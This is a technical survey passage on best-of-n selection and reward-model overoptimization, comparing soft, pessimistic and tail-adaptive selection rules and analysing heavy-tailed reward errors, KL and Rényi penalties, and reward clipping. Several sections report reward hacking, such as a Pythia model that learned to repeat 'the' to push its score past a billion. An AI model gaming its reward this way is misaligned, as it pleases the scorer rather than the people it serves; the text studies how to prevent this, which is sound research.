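Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse this rule for scores that have been converted to quantiles. They prove that its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, is at most

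log( n / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−k)) ).

The fraction inside the logarithm also limits how much the rule can raise any output's probability. It is 1 for a single candidate and approaches e^k as n grows, whereas best-of-n has no such limit as n grows. Aminian and colleagues found in theory and in experiments that softening reduces the harm from overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

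Converting to quantiles is essential when raw scores have a heavy tail. If the top two raw scores are 60 and 10 and k is 1, exponential weights favour the first by a factor of e^50, so the soft rule almost always picks the outlier. With quantiles, the two candidates would have nearly equal weights.

Huang and colleagues propose linear weights instead. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

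1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the average of max(U − c, 0)/β equals 1, where β sets the degree of caution.
3. Go through the candidates, accepting each with probability proportional to max(U − c, 0), so that a candidate with the highest possible score is always accepted.
4. Return the first accepted candidate, or an extra random draw if there is none.

Candidates below the cutoff are never selected in step 3, and a larger β lowers the cutoff. With the right β, the regret is at most a constant times √C · ε, which matches the theoretical minimum. In the example with C = 20 and ε = 0.02, reaching this bound takes about 220 candidates instead of 100, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For a fixed β, drawing more candidates never weakens the guarantee. But choosing β well requires the same unknown quantities as choosing n.

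Linear weights, which pick candidates in proportion to their scores without a cutoff, also keep expected quality above the average when the error is heavy-tailed. If scores are positive with a finite mean and error is independent of quality, expected quality in a large pool approaches E[V] + Var(V)/E[U], whatever the tail of the error. The gain may be small. When quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows the power law with exponent 2 and minimum 1, the gain is about 0.03.

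Sriraman and Block's simpler rule is to draw n candidates and pick one at random from the top 1/M by score. This approximates a random draw from the reference model's outputs that score above a fixed threshold. Drawing more candidates only locates that threshold more precisely, so the expected quality levels off at the average for outputs above it.

The next table compares these rules for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The softer rules select from a very large pool of candidates, with settings that let each rule raise an output's probability at most tenfold. The last column gives the upper limit on the winner's expected error as a multiple of the RMS error.

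| Rule | Largest increase in probability | Average score | Limit on error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 10 | 10-fold | 0.91 | 2.3 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000-fold | 0.999 | 22 |
| Soft best-of-n, k = 10 | 10-fold | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Pessimistic selection, β = 0.02 | 10-fold | 0.93 | 2.6 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 10-fold | 0.95 | 3.2 |

Soft best-of-n with a huge pool performs almost exactly like best-of-10. The other two rules reach somewhat higher scores but allow somewhat more error. A smaller n therefore gives much of the benefit of softening with a fraction of the compute. A softer rule is more useful when someone has already generated a large pool, or when the best setting lies between two whole values of n. Sriraman and Block themselves expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant unless a user needs performance that doesn't decline as n grows.

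Another cautious approach is to lower the scores of outputs that appear unlike the reward model's training data, because the model's scores are probably least reliable there. This can remove exploits that a softer rule would only select less often. But an unusual answer may also be unusually good, and Azizzadenesheli and colleagues' result about noisy boxes suggests that a penalty proportional to uncertainty can fail badly even when the uncertainty is known exactly. Sriraman and Block mention a pessimistic version of best-of-n based on estimated uncertainty, but say that neither it nor similar remedies have substantially better guarantees than ordinary best-of-n.

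### Pessimistic selection in practice

Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm on the benchmarks GSM8K and MATH and on the mathematics and chemistry parts of the knowledge test MMLU. They generated 20,000 responses per prompt and drew pools of up to 8,192 from them. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, on two of the tasks.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimistic | GSM8K, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n |
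| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.9 | −5.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 5.6 | 4.1 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.0 | 12.1 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | 12.4 | 13.1 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n made GSM8K answers worse than random ones, and the pessimistic rule avoided this loss. Across all three tasks, the pessimistic rule did better in eight of twelve comparisons, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues attribute the small differences to the tasks having answers that are either right or wrong, a setting where their theory predicts that best-of-n will be nearly optimal.

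The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because that rule used its best β while best-of-n had to use all 8,192 candidates. A fairer comparison would have used the best n for best-of-n. According to Sriraman and Block, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the pessimistic rule in practice, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed.

### Best-of-Tails

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that neither exponential nor linear weights suit every prompt, and that the distribution of scores can indicate which to use. Their method gives a candidate with score r the weight

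(1 + (α − 1) · r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight e^(r/λ). At α = 2 it is the linear weight 1 + r/λ.

What Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail is not a power law. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and look at how many are close to the maximum, using the model

P(1 − r ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ).

The tail is called heavy when κ is large and light when κ is small. When κ is 5, 63% of outputs score above 0.9, compared with one in 100,000 when κ is 0.2. The names describe the distribution of 1/(1 − r), which follows a power law with exponent 1/κ. A heavy tail in this sense means many scores near a fixed ceiling, whereas Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns rare errors of unlimited size.

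The method has four steps:

1. Draw and score n candidates.
2. Estimate κ from the top √n scores with the Hill estimator, a standard formula for power-law tails. Here it averages the logarithm of how many times closer each top score is to 1 than the next score below the group.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts.
4. Pick a candidate at random according to the weights.

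Prompts with many scores near the maximum therefore get nearly linear weights, and prompts with few get nearly exponential ones. Hsu and colleagues justify this with an upper bound on regret, which combines the gain in score with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. When κ is large, the penalty becomes very large for exponential weights as λ shrinks, but not for linear weights. When κ is small, the penalties are similar and exponential weights gain more. However, the bound measures gain by the reward model's score, so the argument doesn't establish that κ indicates where the reward model is wrong.

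The method can treat power-law scores, the dangerous case in Kwa and colleagues' theory, as if they had a light tail. Suppose scores follow a power law with exponent 2 and minimum 1, and dividing by 50 brings them into the required range. In a typical pool of 100, the highest score is about 10, or 0.2 after scaling, and nearly all the others are below 0.15. The estimate of κ is then about 0.05. With κ₀ = 0.1, the value Hsu and colleagues used to illustrate one of their tests, α is about 1.3, so the weights are closer to the exponential ones used for a light tail than to linear ones.

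Hsu and colleagues compared their method with best-of-n, soft best-of-n and the pessimistic rule. For GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, they combined three reference models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B) with the same four reward models Huang and colleagues used. They generated 4,096 responses per prompt, drew pools of 1 to 1,024 from these, and averaged the results over ten trials. They also tested open-ended instructions from AlpacaFarm, generating answers with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and using scores from a separate reward model as the measure of true quality.

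As n grew, true quality tended to peak and then decline under best-of-n and soft best-of-n, while it levelled off early under the pessimistic rule. Best-of-Tails generally avoided the decline and reached a higher peak than the pessimistic rule. It beat all the others on MATH with Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM, matched best-of-n on MMLU with Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM, and ended up close to the pessimistic rule on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM.

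These results support a compromise between exponential and linear weights, but they don't isolate the value of estimating the tail. The softer rules in the comparison correspond to α = 1 and α = 2. A fixed α of 1.5 for every prompt might have done as well as the adaptive method.

The linear weights in Best-of-Tails are also much weaker than Huang and colleagues' because they have no cutoff. When scores are evenly spread, the weight 1 + r/λ can at most double an output's probability, however small λ is, while the pessimistic rule in the earlier table raises it tenfold. Some of the gain Best-of-Tails gets from moving α below 2 may simply come from stronger selection.

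Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and inaccurate when the scores form several clusters. With 16 candidates, the estimate uses the top four scores and the one just below them.

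## Why best-of-n ignores the scale of the scores

Best-of-Tails adapts its weights to the distribution of the scores. Ordinary best-of-n can't do this, because it uses only the order of the scores. Any strictly increasing transformation, such as doubling, cubing or exponentiating every score, leaves the winner unchanged, even though some of these transformations can turn a light tail into a heavy one.

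### One ranking, many tails

If scores follow a normal distribution, their exponentials follow a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. If a score U is exponentially distributed with mean 1, e^(U/2) follows a power law with exponent 2. Replacing each score with its quantile spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1, whatever their original distribution.

The next table shows the effect of such transformations on two earlier examples in which quality is standard normal. In the first two rows the error is normal with standard deviation 1, and in the last two it follows a power law with exponent 2.

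| Score | Upper tail of the scores | Quality, best of 16 | Quality, best of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V + X, normal error | Light | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| e^(V + X), normal error | Heavy | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| V + X, power-law error | Heavy | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| Quantile of V + X, power-law error | None above 1 | 0.7 | 0.08 |

The tail of the scores alone therefore doesn't determine whether best-of-n works. Gui and colleagues tested this on 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, to find which measurements predict when limiting best-of-n to fewer than 32 candidates improves accuracy. They rated each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random case where the limit helps above a random case where it doesn't. The spread of the top scores had an AUC of 0.36, no better than guessing, while the reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers had an AUC of 0.97. These estimates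 are rough, because a limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests.

The scale of a reward model's scores is partly a convention of its training. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that the Bradley–Terry formula follows from assuming that differences in annotators' biases have a logistic distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives the older Thurstone model, which has a different scale. Suppose each answer's score reflects how often annotators prefer it to one fixed reference answer. An answer that wins 99% of the time scores 4.6 under Bradley–Terry and 2.3 under Thurstone, and one that loses only once in a million comparisons scores 13.8 and 4.8. High Thurstone scores grow roughly like the square root of Bradley–Terry scores, so an exponential tail on the Bradley–Terry scale looks like a normal tail on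 the Thurstone scale. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, which is enough for best-of-n.

Comparisons of spread also depend on the scale. In the earlier example, right answers have normal scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have normal scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25. The larger spread of the wrong answers eventually brings accuracy to 0. After exponentiation, the right answers have the larger variance, about 35 against 18, but accuracy still falls to 0. The variances that Yano and colleagues published therefore indicate the limit only to the extent that the scores are roughly normal.

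### The quantile formula

The formula that Khalaf and colleagues use to tune n avoids these problems, because it depends on the scores only through their ranks. Let g(q), written m(q) in the previous section, be the average true quality of the outputs at score quantile q. (Here g is a function of the quantile, whereas g(t) earlier was the average quality above a threshold.) If scores are continuous, q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the formula follows in three steps:

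1. A candidate at quantile q outscores any one other candidate with probability q, and all n − 1 others with probability q^(n−1).
2. Averaged over q, one candidate therefore contributes the integral of g(q) · q^(n−1) to the winner's expected quality.
3. All n candidates contribute equally, so the total is n times as large.

The result is

E[V of the winner] = ∫ g(q) · n · q^(n−1) dq, taken from 0 to 1.

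Increasing n changes only the weights n · q^(n−1), shifting them towards q = 1. With 16 candidates, half of the total weight lies on the top 4% of outputs. With 100 candidates, half lies on the top 0.7%, and with 1,000, on the top 0.07%. If g(q) approaches a limit as q approaches 1, the winner's expected quality approaches the same limit as n increases.

Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more candidate. If g is smooth with slope g′, going from n to n + 1 candidates changes expected quality by

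∫ q^n · (1 − q) · g′(q) dq.

The factor q^n · (1 − q) is the probability that the first n candidates all fall below quantile q and the next candidate lands above it. It is largest at q = n/(n + 1), so the effect of another candidate on expected quality depends mainly on whether g is rising or falling near that quantile. Adding a candidate cannot lower expected quality if g never decreases.

A small pool provides little information about the top of g. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and two reward models have the same g except among the top 0.1% of outputs. The average quality of the outputs they select can then differ by at most 0.016 with 16 candidates, but by as much as 0.63 with 1,000. Gui and colleagues conclude that results from a pool of any finite size cannot establish that quality keeps rising with larger pools.

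The same weights also give the winner's expected score, which *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives by replacing g(q) with the score at quantile q. Unlike quality, the expected score changes with the scale. In the first two rows of the table, going from 16 to 1,000 candidates raises a typical winning score from about 2.5 to 4.6 on the original scale, and from about 12 to 100 after exponentiation. Quality rises from 1.25 to 2.29 on both scales.

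### What remains of the heavy-tail claim

Theorem 5, the result of Kwa and colleagues about very high scores, depends on the tail of the error, measured in units of true quality. Because the theorem assumes V and X are independent, their distributions determine how often each quality occurs with each score, and therefore g. The tail condition then makes g(q) return to average quality as q approaches 1.

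Exponentiating the scores makes the error depend on the answer's quality, V. If the score is e^(V + X), the error is e^(V + X) − V. This error is heavy-tailed and quality is normal, yet the winner's quality grows without limit as n grows. Theorem 5 requires independence, so it doesn't apply here. Better answers tend to have larger errors, with a median error of 1 at quality 0 and about 5.4 at quality 2.

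For a real reward model, we should therefore ask whether some increasing transformation makes the score equal to quality plus an independent error. If one does, the tail of the error on that scale matters, and the tail on the original scale may be misleading. Suppose wrong answers have power-law scores with exponent 2, and right answers have scores twice as large. These scores are heavy-tailed, but the logarithm of a wrong answer's score is exponential with rate 2, and being right adds log 2. Selection from a very large pool then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(2 log 2) = 4. If 30% of candidates are right, accuracy rises to 63% and levels off.

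For right-or-wrong tasks, independence is a weaker assumption than it seems. Suppose scores are continuous and cover the same range for both right and wrong answers. If, for every score within that range, right answers are more likely than wrong ones to exceed it, then some increasing transformation makes the two groups' scores differ only by a constant shift. The assumption is more restrictive when quality has more than two levels, because one transformation has to work for all of them.

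If a suitable scale exists, the shape of the error matters at ordinary scores as well as in the limit. Gui and colleagues prove that expected quality never falls as the score rises, for every distribution of quality, if and only if the logarithm of the error's density is concave. The normal and exponential distributions meet this condition, but power laws and the lognormal don't.

### Training against the score

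Developers also use reward models to change the language model itself, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training commonly aims to maximise

E[U] − β · KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average score E[U] depends on the size of each score, so scale matters here. In the ideal solution, an output's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(U/β). Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, and exponentiating them can destroy the solution altogether.

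Kwa and colleagues' first four theorems concern this setting. Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. The proof constructs one by raising the total probability of values above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean. The divergence is roughly

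(c/t) · log( c / (t · P(U > t)) ).

With a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t grows. The next table shows this for a power law with exponent 2, minimum 1 and mean 2, using c = 10.

| Threshold t | Original probability above t | New probability above t | New mean | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.08 |
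| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 22 | 0.0013 |

Theorem 2 gives the opposite result for light tails, where a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. For a normal distribution, the largest possible gain is √(2 · KL) standard deviations, so a divergence of 0.0013 allows a gain of only 0.05 standard deviations.

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models, which generate text one token at a time. Because the score depends only on the finished text, the proof can raise the probabilities of whole outputs according to their scores, then derive the next-token probabilities that produce this distribution. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, a model can therefore have an enormous average score and still be almost identical to the reference model.

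None of these three theorems assumes that error and quality are independent. If quality is light-tailed and the error makes the score heavy-tailed, there are models whose scores grow without bound as their divergence from the reference model goes to zero. In the limit, their average quality is no higher than the reference model's. However, the theorems show only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence. They consider failure likely if developers cap the divergence, because making rare exploits more extreme raises the score without increasing the divergence.

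Theorem 4 covers the case where error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound. In this case, the ideal model's expected quality grows without limit as β goes to zero. The weight e^(U/β) splits into e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), and the second factor has the same average at every level of quality because error and quality are independent. The ideal model's quality therefore has the same distribution as if training had used true quality with the same β. If quality is standard normal before training, its expected value after training is 1/β.

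Theorem 4 needs a stricter condition than the one it states. Kwa and colleagues count exponential error as light-tailed, but if the error X is exponential with rate λ, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite once β is at or below 1/λ. No ideal model exists for those values of β, so the limit as β goes to zero is undefined. The conclusion holds if the error's tail falls faster than every exponential.

### A training run with an artificial bonus

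Kwa and colleagues also trained the language model Pythia 1B on a heavy-tailed reward. They used the score from a reward model derived from Pythia 1B as the true quality, and the training score added a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on the number of times "the" appeared. Responses could be up to 256 tokens long, and the software adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5.

Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text but used "the" more than usual. Later it repeated the word constantly, and its score exceeded a billion. The experiment shows that a KL penalty can fail in practice, but only with an error designed to be extreme. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented this result.

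Best-of-n with the same score would also favour answers that use "the" often, but it could choose only among texts the reference model had already written. Training can gradually shift the model towards texts it would originally almost never have produced, and the size of the bonus drives that shift. In best-of-n, a bonus of a billion has the same effect as one just large enough to give an answer the top score.

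### Clipping and reshaping the reward

Limiting large rewards also helps with less artificial scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that a ceiling on the reward substantially reduced reward hacking in training. A lower ceiling worked much like a stronger KL penalty. Transforming the reward with a curve that rose slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly gave worse early results and was followed by reward hacking later.

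*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) replaces the score r with log σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of a good reference answer. The new score is nearly linear far below r₀ and levels off above it. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, training on the raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the second answer's probability by about ten relative to the first, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues found that the transformation reduced reward hacking in models trained to be helpful or harmless.

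This transformation is strictly increasing for any one prompt, so best-of-n would select the same answers before and after it. Clipping differs because it creates ties. Suppose scores are clipped at a ceiling that 1% of outputs exceed, and best-of-n breaks ties at random. In a pool of 16, two or more candidates exceed the ceiling only about 1% of the time, so clipping rarely affects which answer is selected. In a pool of 1,000, two or more almost always exceed it, and the user gets a random answer from the top 1%. Clipping can then prevent a decline in quality, but only because it discards the order of the highest scores.

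Ties from rounding are usually harmless. Jacobson and colleagues stored 960 scores per prompt in a low-precision number format, which left 6–40% as many distinct values on average. With 80 or more candidates, the resulting ties lowered the winner's average quantile by at most about 0.001.

### Zhang and colleagues' bound on the score

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study training and best-of-n together. They assume that scores have sub-Weibull tails, meaning that for some constants K and θ,

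P(|U| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · e^(−(t/K)^θ).

Normal scores meet this condition with θ = 2 and exponential scores with θ = 1. Values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails, but power-law and lognormal tails are too heavy to meet the condition for any θ.

For training, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence of order α above 1:

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log E[ratio^(α−1)],

where the ratio is an output's new probability divided by its original one, and the average is over the trained model's outputs. KL averages only the logarithm of this ratio, so a huge increase in the probability of a few outputs costs little. In the power-law example for Theorem 1, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 at both thresholds, while KL falls from 0.08 to 0.0013. With a Rényi limit of order 2, the best weights are linear above a cutoff, as in Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule.

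To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. They made the training scores heavy-tailed with the order-preserving transformation

r → sign(r) · |r|^κ, for κ = 1, 6, 8 and 10.

With κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The stronger model's score under the KL penalty with κ above 1 rose and then collapsed as training moved away from the reference model. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. In a second experiment, a model learned token sequences that exploit a reward model's flaws. The score from a separate reward model again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4.

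These experiments used β = 1 for every penalty. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall. The power transformation still illustrates the difference from best-of-n, which would choose the same answers for all four values of κ.

Theorem 5.3 is Zhang and colleagues' result for best-of-n. They first bound its Rényi divergence from the reference model by

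(1/(α − 1)) · log( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) ),

which is roughly log n for large n. They then use this to show that the winner's expected score exceeds the reference model's average by at most an amount of order (log n)^(1/θ). From this they conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart when scores are sub-Weibull.

That conclusion holds only if catastrophic Goodhart means a runaway score. Kwa and colleagues' definition also requires that high scores bring no gain in true quality, and Theorem 5.3 has no term for true quality. The score can therefore stay within the theorem's limit on growth while the selected response becomes no better than a random one.

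For example, suppose quality is standard normal and independent of an error with tail P(X > x) = e^(−√x). The score is sub-Weibull with θ = 1/2, so Theorem 5.3 applies. The error is subexponential and has a heavier tail than quality, so Theorem 5 also applies.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | About 58 | About 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | About 209 | About 0.04 |

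The score grows roughly like (log n)², as Theorem 5.3 allows, while quality returns to the average of 0. A bound on the score alone could not rule out this return to average. For example, if we replace each score with its quantile, the winning score cannot exceed 1, but best-of-n still selects the same answers.

At a fixed n, best-of-n can't push the expected score arbitrarily high, even with power-law tails. If scores are nonnegative with a finite mean, the winner's expected score is at most n times the average score, by the n-fold bound from the previous section. Theorem 5.3 gives a much tighter bound for large n, but the basic contrast with KL-penalised training doesn't depend on sub-Weibull tails.

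### Selection rules that do depend on scale

Soft best-of-n uses the weights e^(k·U), so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling k. Its guarantees also depend on the scale. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the expected score falls short of its limit for a large pool by at most a fraction M/(M + n), where M = e^k / E[e^(k·U)] − 1. If scores are evenly spread, M is about 9 for k = 10 and 99 for k = 100, so with 16 candidates the shortfall is at most about 36% for k = 10 and 86% for k = 100.

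Best-of-Tails also depends on the scale of the scores, not only on their ranking. Hsu and colleagues measure the tail by how closely scores cluster near 1. Replacing every score r with 1 − (1 − r)² preserves the order but doubles their tail parameter κ. Yano and colleagues' stopping rule depends on scale because it fits normal distributions to the scores. An order-preserving transformation could therefore make it stop at a different n, even though the best n would be the same.

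Adding or averaging scores from several reward models makes their scale matter, even if the final step is ordinary best-of-n. Wang and colleagues give an example with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The first answer beats the reference answer 90% of the time on both. The second does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their summed Bradley–Terry scores both equal log 81. After the log-sigmoid transformation, the first answer has the higher sum, log 0.81 against log 0.45. The transformation leaves each model's ranking unchanged, but it changes how much a very high score on one property can make up for a low score on the other.

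## Where the limit theorems do not fit language-model outputs

Theorems 5 and 6 assume that each candidate's quality and error are drawn independently, from distributions that don't depend on the other candidates. Their conclusions hold as the score threshold, and with it the number of candidates, goes to infinity. Language models and reward models violate several of these assumptions. Some violations matter only for pools too large for anyone to draw, but others can change the result with 16 candidates.

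### Finite outputs and finite scores

A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary and stops at a maximum length, so it has a finite number of possible outputs. Kwa and colleagues put the number of token sequences in their setting at more than 10^2000. Scores are also bounded, because computers store them in formats with a largest value, which is 65,504 for standard 16-bit floating-point numbers. The probability of a score above the maximum is zero, so no real reward model has heavy-tailed scores or errors in the strict sense.

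Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They call a distribution "effectively heavy-tailed" if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

If the error has an upper limit, the pessimistic result reverses as the pool grows without bound. When quality and error are independent and both have a maximum, an answer can score near the top of the range only if both are near their maximum. A large enough pool therefore yields the best possible quality, however slowly the error's tail falls before the cutoff. Suppose 30% of answers are right, right answers have quality 1 and wrong ones 0, and the error follows the power law with exponent 2 and minimum 1, cut off at 1,000. Only right answers can score above 1,000, so accuracy eventually reaches 100%. But a score above 1,000 occurs only about once in 1.7 billion draws. Accuracy is about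 32% with 1,000 candidates and about 30% with a million, as it would be without the cutoff.

The optimistic result has the same weakness, since the unlimited gains in quality in Theorem 6 are impossible with a finite set of outputs. Even if quality had no limit, selection with a light-tailed error could still lower quality if large errors were not rare enough. Suppose quality is standard normal and the error is normal with standard deviation 0.5 for 99% of answers and 10 for the other 1%, regardless of their quality. This error meets the conditions of Theorem 6, but the winner's expected quality peaks at about 1.7 with around 50 candidates and drops to about 0.2 with 1,000. It then rises again, consistent with the theorem, but passing the earlier peak would take more than 10^60 candidates. With up to a few thousand candidates, the results therefore look like those of a heavy-tailed error.

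### One fixed error for each output

A reward model usually gives identical answers the same score, so they also have the same error. The theorems instead treat the error as a new random draw for every candidate.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, work with a finite set of outputs that all have different scores. Let F(y) be the probability that the reference model produces an output scoring no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it produces one scoring strictly lower. Best-of-n then returns y with probability

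F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

For the top-scoring output, F is 1 and F⁻ is below 1, so this probability goes to 1 as n grows. Best-of-n for a single prompt therefore converges to one particular text. If several texts tie for the top score and the method breaks ties at random, the limit is a random choice among them, weighted by how often the reference model writes each one.

One of Beirami and colleagues' examples has 200 possible outputs. The three highest-scoring outputs, A, B and C, have probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The formula gives the following chances of selection.

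| Output | Best of 16 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, highest score | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| B, second highest | 1.6% | 9.5% | 63% | 90% | 0% |
| C, third highest | 80% | 90% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Any other | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If A and C are right and B is wrong, accuracy is high at 100 candidates, collapses by 10,000 and recovers by a million. These changes depend on the quality of the three texts, not on the tail of the error.

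On a right-or-wrong task without ties, accuracy on each prompt goes to either 0 or 100% as the pool grows, so it can match the accuracy of random answers only by coincidence. Accuracy over a whole benchmark may also happen to level off at the random value. Even then, a user who gets a wrong answer from a very large pool and tries again will get the same wrong answer, whereas fresh random draws would eventually include a right one. Averaging over many reward models can also produce accuracy no better than random, if each model gives its highest score to a different text.

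Finding the limiting text, which is the one with the top score, is usually possible only when outputs are very short. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes using ten open reward models to rank every one-token response to a prompt. Kwa and colleagues searched for longer token sequences that a reward model scored highly. Their reference model, Llama 2, would write the best one they found about once in 10^582 draws.

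Fixed errors can also make selection worse than random at small n, even if the errors are unrelated to quality. Suppose a language model gives one right answer, always in the same words, half the time. Otherwise it gives one of 1,000 equally likely wrong answers. Each distinct text has received its error at random, and the errors are so large that they alone decide the ranking.

If every draw had a fresh error, accuracy would be 50% for any n. With fixed errors, all copies of the right answer share one error, so together they have only one chance to get the highest score. A pool of 16 contains about eight different wrong answers, each with its own chance. Averaged over the possible errors, accuracy is about 12% with 16 candidates and 2% with 100. The effect reverses if the model repeats one wrong answer half of the time and has 1,000 ways of being right, which raises accuracy with 16 candidates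 to about 88%. Fixed errors undermine both theorems because they favour whichever kind of answer comes in more versions.

This effect is strongest for short answers. Two long solutions rarely match word for word, even when they reach the same result, so a reward model's errors on them can differ.

### Pools too small for the limit to matter

Suppose quality is standard normal and the error follows Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 0.5. The scaled error has the tail

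P(X > x) = (1/π) · (arctan(1/(2x)) − 2x/(1 + 4x²)),

which falls roughly like 1/(38x³) for large x. Theorem 5 applies, so the winner's expected quality returns to the average as n grows. At moderate values, though, quality still has the heavier tail.

| Value x | Quality above x | Error above x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 49 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 320 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 1,050 |
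| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 4,800 |

The two tails cross just above 3.1, a value that quality and error each exceed about once in 1,200 draws. In a pool of far fewer than 1,200 draws, the largest quality is usually greater than the largest error. The next table compares the winner's expected quality under this error and under normal error with the same standard deviation.

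| Error | Best of 16 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

With Student's t error, quality peaks at roughly 150 candidates, before the tails cross, because large errors already determine a few selections while most selected answers are still good. This fits Kwa and colleagues' simulation of the same case at twice the scale, where the decline began between 100 and 1,000 candidates. Even with 10,000 candidates, the selected answer is clearly better than a random draw.

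Most people who use best-of-n stay below the crossover. Coding agents make a few attempts, and tests of reward models commonly use between 8 and 128 candidates. Jacobson and colleagues allow up to 320 candidates per batch, which they say covers the sizes in related work. They report their main savings against best-of-40. Beirami and colleagues write that the values of n of interest are generally below 1,000. In this example, a pool of 320 candidates gives an expected quality of about 2.0, close to the peak.

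However, the crossover depends heavily on the size of the error. With an error standard deviation of 0.25, the tails cross at about 3.9, which quality exceeds once in 17,000 draws. With a standard deviation of 1, the tails cross at 2.1, which quality exceeds once in 56 draws. The limit can therefore describe a poor reward model at ordinary pool sizes, even when it is irrelevant for a good one.

Small pools also weaken the case for the optimistic theorem, because light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors give almost the same result with 16 candidates. A good result at that size is therefore no evidence of a light tail.

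### Repeated candidates

A sample of n candidates may include duplicates. If a language model has 100 equally likely answers to a prompt, 16 draws contain about 15 different answers, 100 draws contain about 63, and 1,000 draws almost certainly contain them all. Once every answer has appeared, further draws cannot raise the highest score.

Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n, a common formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model, is only an upper bound. It can overstate the divergence when outputs repeat. If no output has a probability above δ, the bound exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is accurate as long as n² is much smaller than 1/δ. It fails for prompts with few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", where it was already far off at about 20 candidates with Gemma 9B.

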